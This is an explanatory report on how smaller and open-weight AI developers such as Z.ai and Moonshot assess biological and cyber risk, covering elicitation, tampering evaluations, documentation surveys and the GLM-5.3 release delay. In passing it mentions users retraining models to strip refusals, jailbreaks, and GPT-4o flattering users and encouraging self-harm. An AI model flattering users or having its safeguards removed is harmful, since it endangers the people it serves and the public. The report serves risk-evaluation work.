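# How smaller and open-weight AI developers get biological and cyber risk assessments

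## What a risk assessment requires and which developers lack the staff for it

A domain risk assessment uses specialist knowledge to judge how much an AI model could help someone cause serious harm in one field. The main fields are biology, where a model might help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and cyber security, where it might help someone break into computer systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish long accounts of these assessments. Many smaller developers publish little or nothing about them, although some of their models are only months behind the best. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found its overall ability similar to that of an OpenAI model from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

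GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), run it on their own machines and modify it. Publishing the weights makes a risk assessment more important and harder to do well.

### The steps of an assessment

Developers assess risk in different ways, but the more detailed published accounts have similar parts. An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what skill and resources they would have, and at which stage an AI model's help would make a difference. Google DeepMind divides its biological and chemical scenarios by stage of attack and compares the model's help with what a person could find on the web, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety. The comparison matters because a model adds little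 risk by repeating what a search engine already offers. Building a threat model requires a specialist, because a machine-learning engineer would not ordinarily know which part of a laboratory process defeats most beginners, and so could not tell which kind of help would be dangerous.

The assessors then need tests that approximate the hard stages. Anyone can run a public question set, but a model may have been trained on those questions, so new ones are valuable. Writing them takes a biologist or a security specialist.

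A harmless biology task might start from a routine teaching-laboratory protocol for copying a stretch of DNA. The tester describes a run that produced nothing and asks the model to find the cause, such as a wrong temperature in the heating cycle. A machine-learning team can put the question to the model and store the reply, but it will struggle to invent a believable failure or to mark an answer that is half right. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench follows this pattern. Experts transcribed 52 protocols, each with three questions, and 12 people with doctorates took the test as a baseline. The Future of Life Institute gives their 80th-percentile score as 36.4%. Someone who had not seen this baseline would take a model's score of 40% for a failure, although it would beat most of the 12.

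The standard cyber exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge. The tester puts a practice program with a deliberate flaw on an isolated machine and hides a short string of text, the flag, where the model can reach it by exploiting the flaw. The model gets a command line and succeeds if it submits the string. Because a computer can check the answer, a machine-learning team can run hundreds of these challenges without help. CAISI used 285 difficult challenges from a teaching platform at Arizona State University, and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them.

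Developers need the security specialist once such challenges no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their latest models solve nearly all the older ones. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below its highest risk level because the model could not independently produce complete, working attacks on well-defended real software. To reach that conclusion, someone had to choose realistic targets and judge how close the attempts came, which can't be done with an answer key.

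A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the tester failed to bring it out. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation. It can include more time, repeated attempts, software tools, better prompts, a version of the model trained not to refuse, or further training on the task itself. The effect can be large. Z.ai's model page *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, in a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the model solved 105 of 869 tasks with two hours for each and 130 with six. CAISI found that the mathematics scores of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. A machine-learning team can do most of this work alone, and probably better than a biologist could, but needs a specialist to judge how much effort is realistic. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits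 signatories to elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers.

Specialists then have to judge what the results would mean for a real attempt. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe its model Claude Opus 4.7. They found it strong at drawing together published work, weak at tasks that needed a new approach, and overconfident about whether particular steps would succeed. An automatic marking script would probably miss that overconfidence. Meta's model Muse Spark scored high enough in biology and chemistry that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to harm, so it classed the model without safeguards as high risk. Even good specialists have incomplete evidence, because written tests capture little of the manual skill that laboratory work demands. Google DeepMind has cited that gap as a reason for trials in which people do the physical work.

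All of this concerns capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses or blocks harmful requests. A machine-learning team can run one alone if it has a ready-made set of requests and some publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), but it still depends on specialists for the requests. CAISI's cyber set has 30 requests, each with a plainly malicious purpose, because so many cyber tasks also serve defenders. Its biology set scores whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. A model could therefore score badly by giving detailed but wrong answers, and the result would reveal little about how much help it could give.

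The last step is the release decision, which managers can make without scientific training, but only as well as their evidence allows. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

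### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs its model as a hosted service can correct a mistake after release, but open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

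The developer also can't see how people use the model once they run it on their own computers. It can't check who they are, watch for suspicious requests or close accounts, as it could if it hosted the model.

Users can disable an open-weight model's refusals. If the developer publishes a content filter alongside the weights, users can leave it switched off. They can also remove refusals trained into the model by training it further, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary purposes.

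Because users can alter an open-weight model, its risk assessment depends more on the capability evaluation than on the safeguard test. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound because they show only how easily a person could misuse the model through prompts. A fuller assessment adds a tampering evaluation, in which testers alter the weights as a malicious user could and then measure the model again. Altering the weights may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A pre-release test of an open-weight model has to finish before the weights can be downloaded, even if customers are already using the model as a hosted service. A gap between the hosted launch and the release of the weights, like the two weeks Z.ai announced, is the last period in which a bad result can still affect whether the weights are released.

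One advantage of open weights is that outsiders can assess a model without anyone's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without using Z.ai's service. But this kind of test comes after the release. Casper and colleagues do not resolve how much danger open-weight models add to a world that already has closed ones.

### Who counts as a smaller developer

A company's value is a poor guide to whether it has the staff for a risk assessment. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at about $7 billion, and by July the market valued it at about $65 billion, according to CAISI. That rise does not show that the company had hired specialists such as virologists. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) groups Z.ai with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as smaller or more specialised Chinese developers with tighter limits on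 computing power and other resources than Alibaba, which was then worth about $380 billion. Its estimates of the value of DeepSeek, a private firm, range from $1 billion to $150 billion.

Specialist staff is a better measure of a smaller developer than wealth or whether it publishes open weights. Here, a smaller developer is one that releases capable models without employing biologists or security specialists to assess them. This definition excludes OpenAI and Google even when they publish open weights, but it could include a wealthy company or a university laboratory.

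The measure is difficult to apply because there is little public evidence about staffing. Z.ai has disclosed the most. It told the Future of Life Institute that its "Safety Center" has ten or more technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that catch harmful content. This is machine-learning work, and Z.ai mentioned no biologist or security specialist in its answer. It also reported that it had retrained its model to test for dangerous behaviour in one area, deception and autonomy, but not in biology or cyber. It had commissioned no outside organisation to test its flagship model for dangerous capabilities before release. Its *GLM-5.3* page credits well over a hundred people with the underlying technical report but doesn't give their roles, so it doesn't show whether any of them are biologists or security specialists.

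There is less evidence about staff at other developers. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute says Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company security team. This suggests that the firm has security expertise, but not that anyone there tests what Qwen could do for an attacker. The institute's index identifies no specialist assessor at DeepSeek or Mistral. These companies have not shown that they have the staff, though they may employ people they have never named.

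Even well-staffed companies buy in expertise. Meta used Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design for its work on biological risk, and the security firm Irregular for cyber. A developer with no specialists of its own has four routes:

- It can have a government institute test the model, chiefly CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- It can use shared industry resources, such as public benchmarks and studies that several companies fund together.
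- It can pay an outside evaluator, meaning a company, nonprofit or academic group that tests models it did not build.
- It can release the model without any specialist assessment.

### Done, published and good

Discussions of these developers often conflate whether a company carried out an assessment, whether it published the assessment, and whether the assessment was any good.

A company may assess its model's risks without publishing the results. Z.ai says that the version of GLM-5 it released was the one that went through its final safety evaluations, which implies that evaluations took place, but the Future of Life Institute found no details of them. Casper and colleagues surveyed model documentation and found no mention of most open-weight safeguards, but they warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Missing documentation is weak evidence that a developer neglected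 the work, but it gives no reason to believe the work was done.

A company may also publish benchmark scores that don't amount to a risk assessment. The GLM-5 technical report gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real open-source software. The institute declined to count this as a risk assessment, which is reasonable because a score alone doesn't specify an attacker or a threshold for concern. The *GLM-5.3* page gives more detail on cyber, with three benchmark results, notes on method and the remark that this ability "developed faster than we expected". It includes no biology results or safeguard tests.

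Quality is the hardest of the three to establish from outside. Under the EU's Code, an evaluation should measure what it sets out to measure, produce results that hold beyond the test, and be reproducible by others. The Future of Life Institute checked whether nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had hired independent experts to review their dangerous-capability evaluations and the conclusions drawn from them. It found no mention of such reviews at any of the nine, although several let outsiders run separate tests. Such tests can produce different results from the developer's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

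## What surveys of model documentation have found

Outsiders can rarely observe how a developer tests its models, so they tend to start by counting what the developer has published. Several groups have done this since 2025, but most counted something broader than biological or cyber evaluations, so their headline figures are easy to misread.

### Safeguards in ten open-weight model families

Casper and colleagues looked at popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Using download figures from 15 October 2025, they picked the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that year. They took each organisation's most downloaded model, counting different sizes of a model as one if they shared a technical report.

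They searched the technical reports and model cards for five safeguards:

- choosing or filtering training data for safety
- training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove
- tampering evaluations
- staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step before publishing the weights
- provenance methods, which help people trace copies and modified versions of a model

For each safeguard they recorded how much the developer had written about it, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper. They did not judge whether the work was any good. Only two of the safeguards turned up at all:

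| Model family | Developer | Safety-related data curation | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
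| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten developers mentioned data curation, and one reported a tampering evaluation in a separate paper on retraining gpt-oss for harmful purposes. No developer mentioned the other three safeguards, and four mentioned none of the five. The researchers also checked six image and video models, most of them chosen because people commonly use them to make deepfakes. Two of the developers' reports mentioned data curation, and none mentioned any other safeguard.

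Some developers probably look better in the data-curation column than they should, because several of the longer passages describe safety training late in a model's development. The studies that Casper and colleagues review suggest that removing whole areas of dangerous science from the data before the main training run holds up better when users later alter the model. But the table understates other work. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released separate filter models, which the researchers excluded because users can leave them off.

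The six developers with an entry are Alibaba and five large American companies. The four without one are DeepSeek, Z.ai, LG AI Research and the research group GSAI-ML. This split is consistent with the idea that developers with fewer specialists publish less, but ten cases are too few to establish it, and LG is a large company. The sample is more than a year old, and Z.ai has since released several newer models.

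A more basic limit is that none of the five safeguards is a capability evaluation in biology or cyber security. A developer could hire virologists to test its model, publish every result and still have an empty row in the table. Another could get credit for data curation by removing sexual images from its training data. The table is good evidence that developers seldom describe safeguards designed for open weights, but it doesn't show how many of the ten tested for biological or cyber risk.

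### Safety sections in ordinary model cards

Two other surveys cover many more models in less depth. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) coded 11 topics in each of 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, but seldom in depth.

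Even the 65% is not a figure for dangerous capabilities. The same researchers built a scoring scheme in which "safety evaluation" covers topics such as jailbreaks, invented facts and unfair bias, while chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk and cyber risk have a separate heading, so a card could have a respectable safety section without mentioning pathogens or hacking.

The researchers applied that scheme to a separate set of 50 models, including closed ones and image models. A program searched the web for each item, and three language models decided by majority vote whether the developer had covered it. CBRN risk and cyber risk were each worth 5 of the 100 points. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most providers scored below 60%. These scores measure how complete the documents are, not how adequate the testing was. For example, a reviewer for the Future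 of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, despite xAI's high score here.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The researchers searched the cards for keywords in categories taken from the US standards agency NIST, and found at least one CBRN keyword in 256 cards and at least one information-security keyword in 288.

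The CBRN and information security figures probably far overstate how many cards discuss a biological or cyber test, because both keyword lists include general terms. The CBRN list includes "weapon" and "nuclear", but also any word beginning with "capabilit" or "danger". The information security list includes "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity". A card that advertises a model's "improved reasoning capabilities" would therefore count under both. Chae and colleagues often found that safety sections contained general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

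Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation and found almost no relationship. Differences in downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). The counts depended much more on the developer. Meta's and Google's model cards used many of these terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. The researchers conclude that user demand does not drive documentation.

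This result is plausible, with some reservations. All 500 models were already popular, so it doesn't show whether popular models have better documentation than obscure ones. A keyword count also scores long boilerplate higher than a short, precise test report. And the 500 cards reflect far fewer than 500 independent decisions, since Qwen models alone make up 19.2% of the sample. Still, if high download numbers put pressure on developers to explain a model's risks, some sign of it should have appeared. A developer without specialists apparently can't expect its users to push it to get an assessment.

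### Biological and cyber evaluations at nine companies

The Future of Life Institute asks more directly about dangerous capabilities. It compared seven companies in July 2025 and eight that December (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Its newest comparison, from July 2026, covers nine. Institute staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and recorded what each company had reported about its flagship model. Seven outside experts then assigned letter grades, and each decided how much weight to give each item.

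Companies differ widely in how much they report. Going by the page references in the index, Meta spent about 19 pages on chemical and biological risk for Muse Spark, and Anthropic spent about 11 for Claude Opus 4.7. xAI covered biology, chemistry and cyber in roughly two pages for Grok 4.1. It compared the model's benchmark scores with those of other models but assigned no level of risk. For DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the entries under biology, cyber, autonomous AI research, scheming and manipulation are all "Not Mentioned". The entry for Z.ai's GLM-5 contains little more than a single cyber benchmark score.

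In the risk assessment category, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F, which the grading scale defines as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." For three of those four companies, the panel's evidence on dangerous-capability testing was essentially that nobody had found any published tests. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. The F is a fair grade for what these companies have made public, but the evidence isn't enough to conclude that they did no credible assessment or left serious harm uncontrolled.

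The institute's survey can sometimes close this gap, because the institute asks companies directly. Z.ai's answer that it had commissioned no outside tests is much better evidence than the index's "no public mention" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. It isn't entirely clear which model the answer covers, though, because the questionnaire names GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's flagship and the institute lists the answer under GLM-5.

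### How much detail the fullest reports contain

A report can mention a biological evaluation and still leave out what a biologist would need to check it. The Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM) is a checklist of those details. Its first version, published in 2025, covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, so it excludes cyber evaluations, red-teaming and trials with human participants. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

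- **Threat:** which danger the test relates to, what result would rule that danger in or out, and an example question
- **Test design:** how many questions there are, and how people or software marked the answers
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, and which techniques they used
- **Results:** average or maximum scores, the uncertainty around them, and scores under other conditions
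- **Comparison:** how human experts did on the same test, or why the developer used another yardstick
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard, which all three had helped to write, to three reports published in spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them separately scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and all three then settled the differences. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

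The survey found that eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied somewhere in the three reports, and another eight were partly satisfied. Individual tests satisfied fewer. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

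Leaving out such details can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other papers, the model outperformed experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more, although the experts had faced a harder format on one of the six.

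The comparison included no reports from smaller developers. A report qualified only if it was public, covered a frontier model and contained information relevant to STREAM, and if the company had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risk. Reed and colleagues write that some other companies, which they don't name, had published no report on their flagship model or too little about these evaluations for a useful comparison. They also capped the sample at three for practical reasons, so a company's absence doesn't prove that its report had too little detail. But the institute's entries from a year later suggest that most of the smaller developers it covers had still published almost nothing that could be scored.

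Leading companies also score low, so missing detail in a smaller company's report doesn't by itself show that nobody assessed the risks. Even a company with a biosecurity team can leave out half of what an expert reader needs. This reasoning doesn't apply to a report that contains no evaluation at all.

### Whether silence means neglect

Casper and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gaps in their table: developers aren't using the safeguards, they use them without documenting it, or effective methods don't exist yet. The lack of effective methods is a reasonable excuse for gaps on tamper-resistant training, where the known techniques still break fairly easily, but a poor one for saying nothing about biology or cyber risk, because public question sets exist for both and xAI has run them and published its scores. For these evaluations, the main explanations are that the developer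 did not run them, ran them without publishing the results, or withheld the results because they were hazardous.

A developer that publishes nothing about biological risk may still have tested for it, and the likelihood depends on how often developers that test publish something. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 100 developers test and 80% of those publish. Sixty developers are then silent, and ten of them have tested, so the chance that a silent developer has tested is one in six. If only 20% publish, 90 are silent and 40 of them have tested, which raises the chance to 44%. None of the surveys measures this publication rate, which is hard to measure because most of what outsiders know about who tests comes from the companies' own publications. A survey of those publications will therefore find that the companies known to test are also the ones that publish.

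There is some indirect evidence for neglect. Almost all the model cards in Mamirov and colleagues' sample included performance metrics, and a company that could show its model was safe would seem to have good reason to add that to the card. Z.ai's survey answer is direct evidence about outside tests, but it doesn't establish what the company's own staff did. Similar answers from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral would be more informative than another reading of their model cards. Accounts from former employees could also help, as could proof that a company had nobody able to design or interpret such a test in the months before a release.

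There is also a case, though a weaker one, that some developers run evaluations without publishing them. Documentation takes staff time and may expose commercial secrets, and Mamirov and colleagues point out that engineers, safety staff and communications teams often work separately, so results can stay on an internal page. Developers also have a reason to withhold worrying results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings from outside evaluators stay internal, including some from government tests. Chinese companies must carry out security assessments and make filings under national rules, and they may have given officials unpublished material. However, the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, so there is no reason to think that those filings contain a biology evaluation. Dated internal records, a regulator's confirmation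 or a statement from an outside evaluator would establish whether a given model had been evaluated.

Some developers may also appear silent because surveyors didn't check everywhere they publish. Google's short report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier document for details of its evaluations, so anyone who coded only the newer report would have missed most of them. Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because the model cards and licences don't refer to it. Surveyors can rule this explanation out by checking company websites, linked papers and older reports, though the work is tedious.

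Developers have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as a biology question that names a pathogen and a difficult production step, or a full description of how testers got the most dangerous answers out of a model. But they can remove those details and still report the rest. OpenAI has published a test question with the sensitive parts redacted, and Meta ran its sensitive evaluations on an isolated computing cluster and still reported its conclusions. Under STREAM, a company gets credit for an item it has left out if it says the item is sensitive and an independent party who has seen the material vouches for it. A developer that had withheld results for this reason would therefore be expected to say so, or to name someone who had checked them.

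The hazard argument is stronger for open-weight models, because malicious users could use a high biology score to choose which free model to download. Publishing even the headline score might therefore be dangerous. That would justify keeping the score secret, but it would also be a strong reason not to release the weights, which are more dangerous than the score. The hazard argument also does little to explain developers' silence about cyber risk, since Z.ai and others publish cyber benchmark scores as evidence of how good their models are.

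For most developers that report no specialist biology assessment, the most likely explanation seems to be that they neglected to do one. It is also quite possible that they did one and didn't publish it, but unlikely that they withheld it because publishing it could be dangerous. The evidence for this ranking is thin, and the ranking could be wrong about any single company. Tests by outsiders after release can show that a model has a dangerous ability its developer never mentioned, but not whether the developer knew about it. Developers could clear up most of the doubt, without helping an attacker, by adding a sentence or two to the model card stating whether anyone tested the released version for biological and cyber risk, who did it and when.

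## What developers did and published for individual releases

The history of a single release sometimes shows who tested the model, whether they finished before the weights came out, and whether their results changed anything. Surveys of documents seldom reveal these details. The best-documented case from a smaller developer is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In August 2026, the company began selling the model as a hosted service but held back the weights for further safety checks.

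### Six releases compared

The table lists what five developers published about biological and cyber risk for six releases. A biological result counts only if it comes from a test of dangerous knowledge or skills, so general science exams don't qualify, even when they include biology questions. For example, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, according to NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its platform. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, so the score is evidence of broad scientific knowledge, but it reveals little about how much the model could help someone produce a pathogen. In the last column, an assessor counts only if it tested for biological or cyber risk and the developer has said so.

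| Release | Biological result | Cyber result | Safeguard test | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Unclear | None | None | None known |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | None | Three benchmarks | None | Security partners, unnamed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | None in NVIDIA's selection | None in NVIDIA's selection | None in NVIDIA's selection | None known |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | None found | None found | Unclear | None found |
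| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | None found | None found | Unclear | None found |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | None found | None found | Unclear | None found |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. For GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber ability, safeguards or agent security, which is a model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the emails and documents it reads. CAISI did not say whether Z.ai had published a biology test. The last three rows come from the Future of Life Institute's search of public documents, which ended on 3 June 2026, and the companies may have published more since.

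DeepSeek and Alibaba may have published CyberGym scores for their models. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page lists scores of 83.3% for a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled 0813 and 78.5% for Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai explains how it ran CyberGym on its own model but not where it got the other scores. A single score would still fall well short of a risk assessment. The lack of published risk assessments matters because some of these models are strong at cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 level with leading closed models released four to seven months before them.

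No developer is known to have published a specialist assessment of biological or cyber risk for any of the six releases. Moonshot and Z.ai came closest. Two governments tested Moonshot's model and published the results, while Z.ai worked with security firms but published little about what they learned.

### Kimi K3 and the gap before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of a joint government test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model was well behind the best American models at cyber attacks, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

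The institutes' timeline is more convincing than NVIDIA's, because the institutes described the release of the weights as still to come when they published. NVIDIA gives 16 July as the model's date on Hugging Face, which would mean the weights were already out. If the institutes are right, they tested the model before its release, and Moonshot had about four days to act on the results. The institutes do not say whether Moonshot asked for the test, helped with it or changed anything afterwards.

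NVIDIA added Kimi K3 to its platform on 20 August, four weeks after the institutes published their test, but its page for the model doesn't mention the test. The page lists ten benchmark results: four for coding, four for images and video, and two for reasoning and knowledge. NVIDIA selected these from the results Moonshot reported, so Moonshot's own documents may contain more. NVIDIA also makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model, but its page gives them no evidence about how large the risk is.

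### How GLM-5.3 became a security concern

Z.ai's reporting on cyber ability has varied from one release to the next. It published a single CyberGym score for GLM-5 and, according to CAISI, no cyber results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two months later it published GLM-5.3's scores on three cyber benchmarks, with GLM-5.2's scores for comparison. This seems to be the first time Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.2, and they helped to show how much better GLM-5.3 was.

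| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build attacks from known flaws | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 247 of 869 |

The Mythos 5 figures come from Baptista and Chen's Reuters report of 14 August 2026. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Z.ai's page lists the same figures under Fable 5, the public version, so it isn't certain which model produced them.

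GLM-5.3 scored only about seven points higher than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, where GLM-5.2 was already strong. It improved more at turning flaws into working attacks, solving more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Defenders also build attacks to learn which flaws are serious, but this skill brings a model much closer to being useful to a criminal than finding flaws does.

Z.ai wrote that cyber ability had grown faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text. But Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained for some of that ability by having the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai intended the model to get better at finding flaws but did not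 intend it to more than double its predecessor's score for exploiting them.

If that is right, the surprise is a reason to involve a security specialist before training starts. Finding a flaw and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge, so a specialist would probably have advised Z.ai to measure both during training. An assessment can also go out of date quickly. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole increase came from about two months of further training. A developer that had carefully assessed GLM-5.2 in June would have needed to repeat the cyber part in August.

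For each of its cyber tests, Z.ai reported the number of tasks, the settings, the limit on time or turns, and the steps it took to stop the model from cheating, such as blocking most of the internet. It also explained that the two-hour and six-hour limits on ExploitGym are not clock time, because it adjusted them for each model's usual speed. The Italian technology firm noze, in *GLM-5.3* (2026), welcomed these notes because they let other people repeat or dispute the results. Z.ai judged the model dangerous enough to delay, but it did not describe an attacker or set a score above which it would have kept the weights private.

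### What happened during the two weeks

On 14 August, Z.ai announced the delay of about two weeks. According to Baptista and Chen, a small group of launch partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a pay-per-use service, so ordinary customers could most likely use the model with some functions restricted.

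Accounts differ on when the delay ended. The firm noze gives 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, based on what it read on Hugging Face on 2 September. The Chinese technology site IT Home, in *Zhipu open-sources GLM-5.3 model weights* (2026), reported on 29 August that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had announced the release the previous evening. The 28 August date is better supported because IT Home reported the announcement within a day. The earlier date might be when Z.ai set up a private Hugging Face page that it opened later. If noze is right, the extra checks lasted 11 days at most.

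Nobody has publicly identified the people who did those checks. IT Home quotes Li Zixuan of Z.ai as saying that the company added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part, but doesn't name them. On its page, Z.ai credits Proximal with running a software engineering benchmark and Artificial Analysis with running one on office work, but it names no outside tester for cyber or biology. Because Z.ai credits outsiders for other results, the omission is a little more telling than it would be on a page that credited nobody.

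Several security teams worked with Z.ai to find flaws in other people's software, which is different from assessing what a criminal could do with GLM-5.3 or how easily someone could get round its refusals. *Zhipu's GLM-5.3 focuses on coding and cybersecurity* (2026), from the financial news outlet Yicai, reports that more than ten teams had been attacking real software since GLM-5.2 and had found 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, in 269 projects. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) instead describes the work as red-teaming the AI, and names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

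The bug hunt is still useful evidence of capability, because it took place on real operating systems and browsers rather than practice targets. It would be better evidence if Z.ai had published how much of the work the specialists did themselves and how many flaws they would have found without the model. The bug hunt can't have been the two-week evaluation, because Yicai reported its results on the day the delay began. The same teams may have gone on to do the evaluation, but that isn't in any of these accounts.

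It is just as hard to find out what the evaluation changed. At the launch, Z.ai said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. All three protections were in place before the delay, and only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

The three cyber results published with the weights are identical to those Z.ai announced on 14 August. If the weights did not change during the two weeks, the evaluation made no difference to what people downloaded. If they did change, Z.ai kept the old scores, which are for a slightly different model from the one people can run.

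No report of the evaluation has appeared on Z.ai's model page or in the news coverage of the release. Before the checks were complete, Z.ai had announced roughly when the delay would end. It may have been ready to wait longer if the results were bad, but it never stated what kind of result would have extended the delay.

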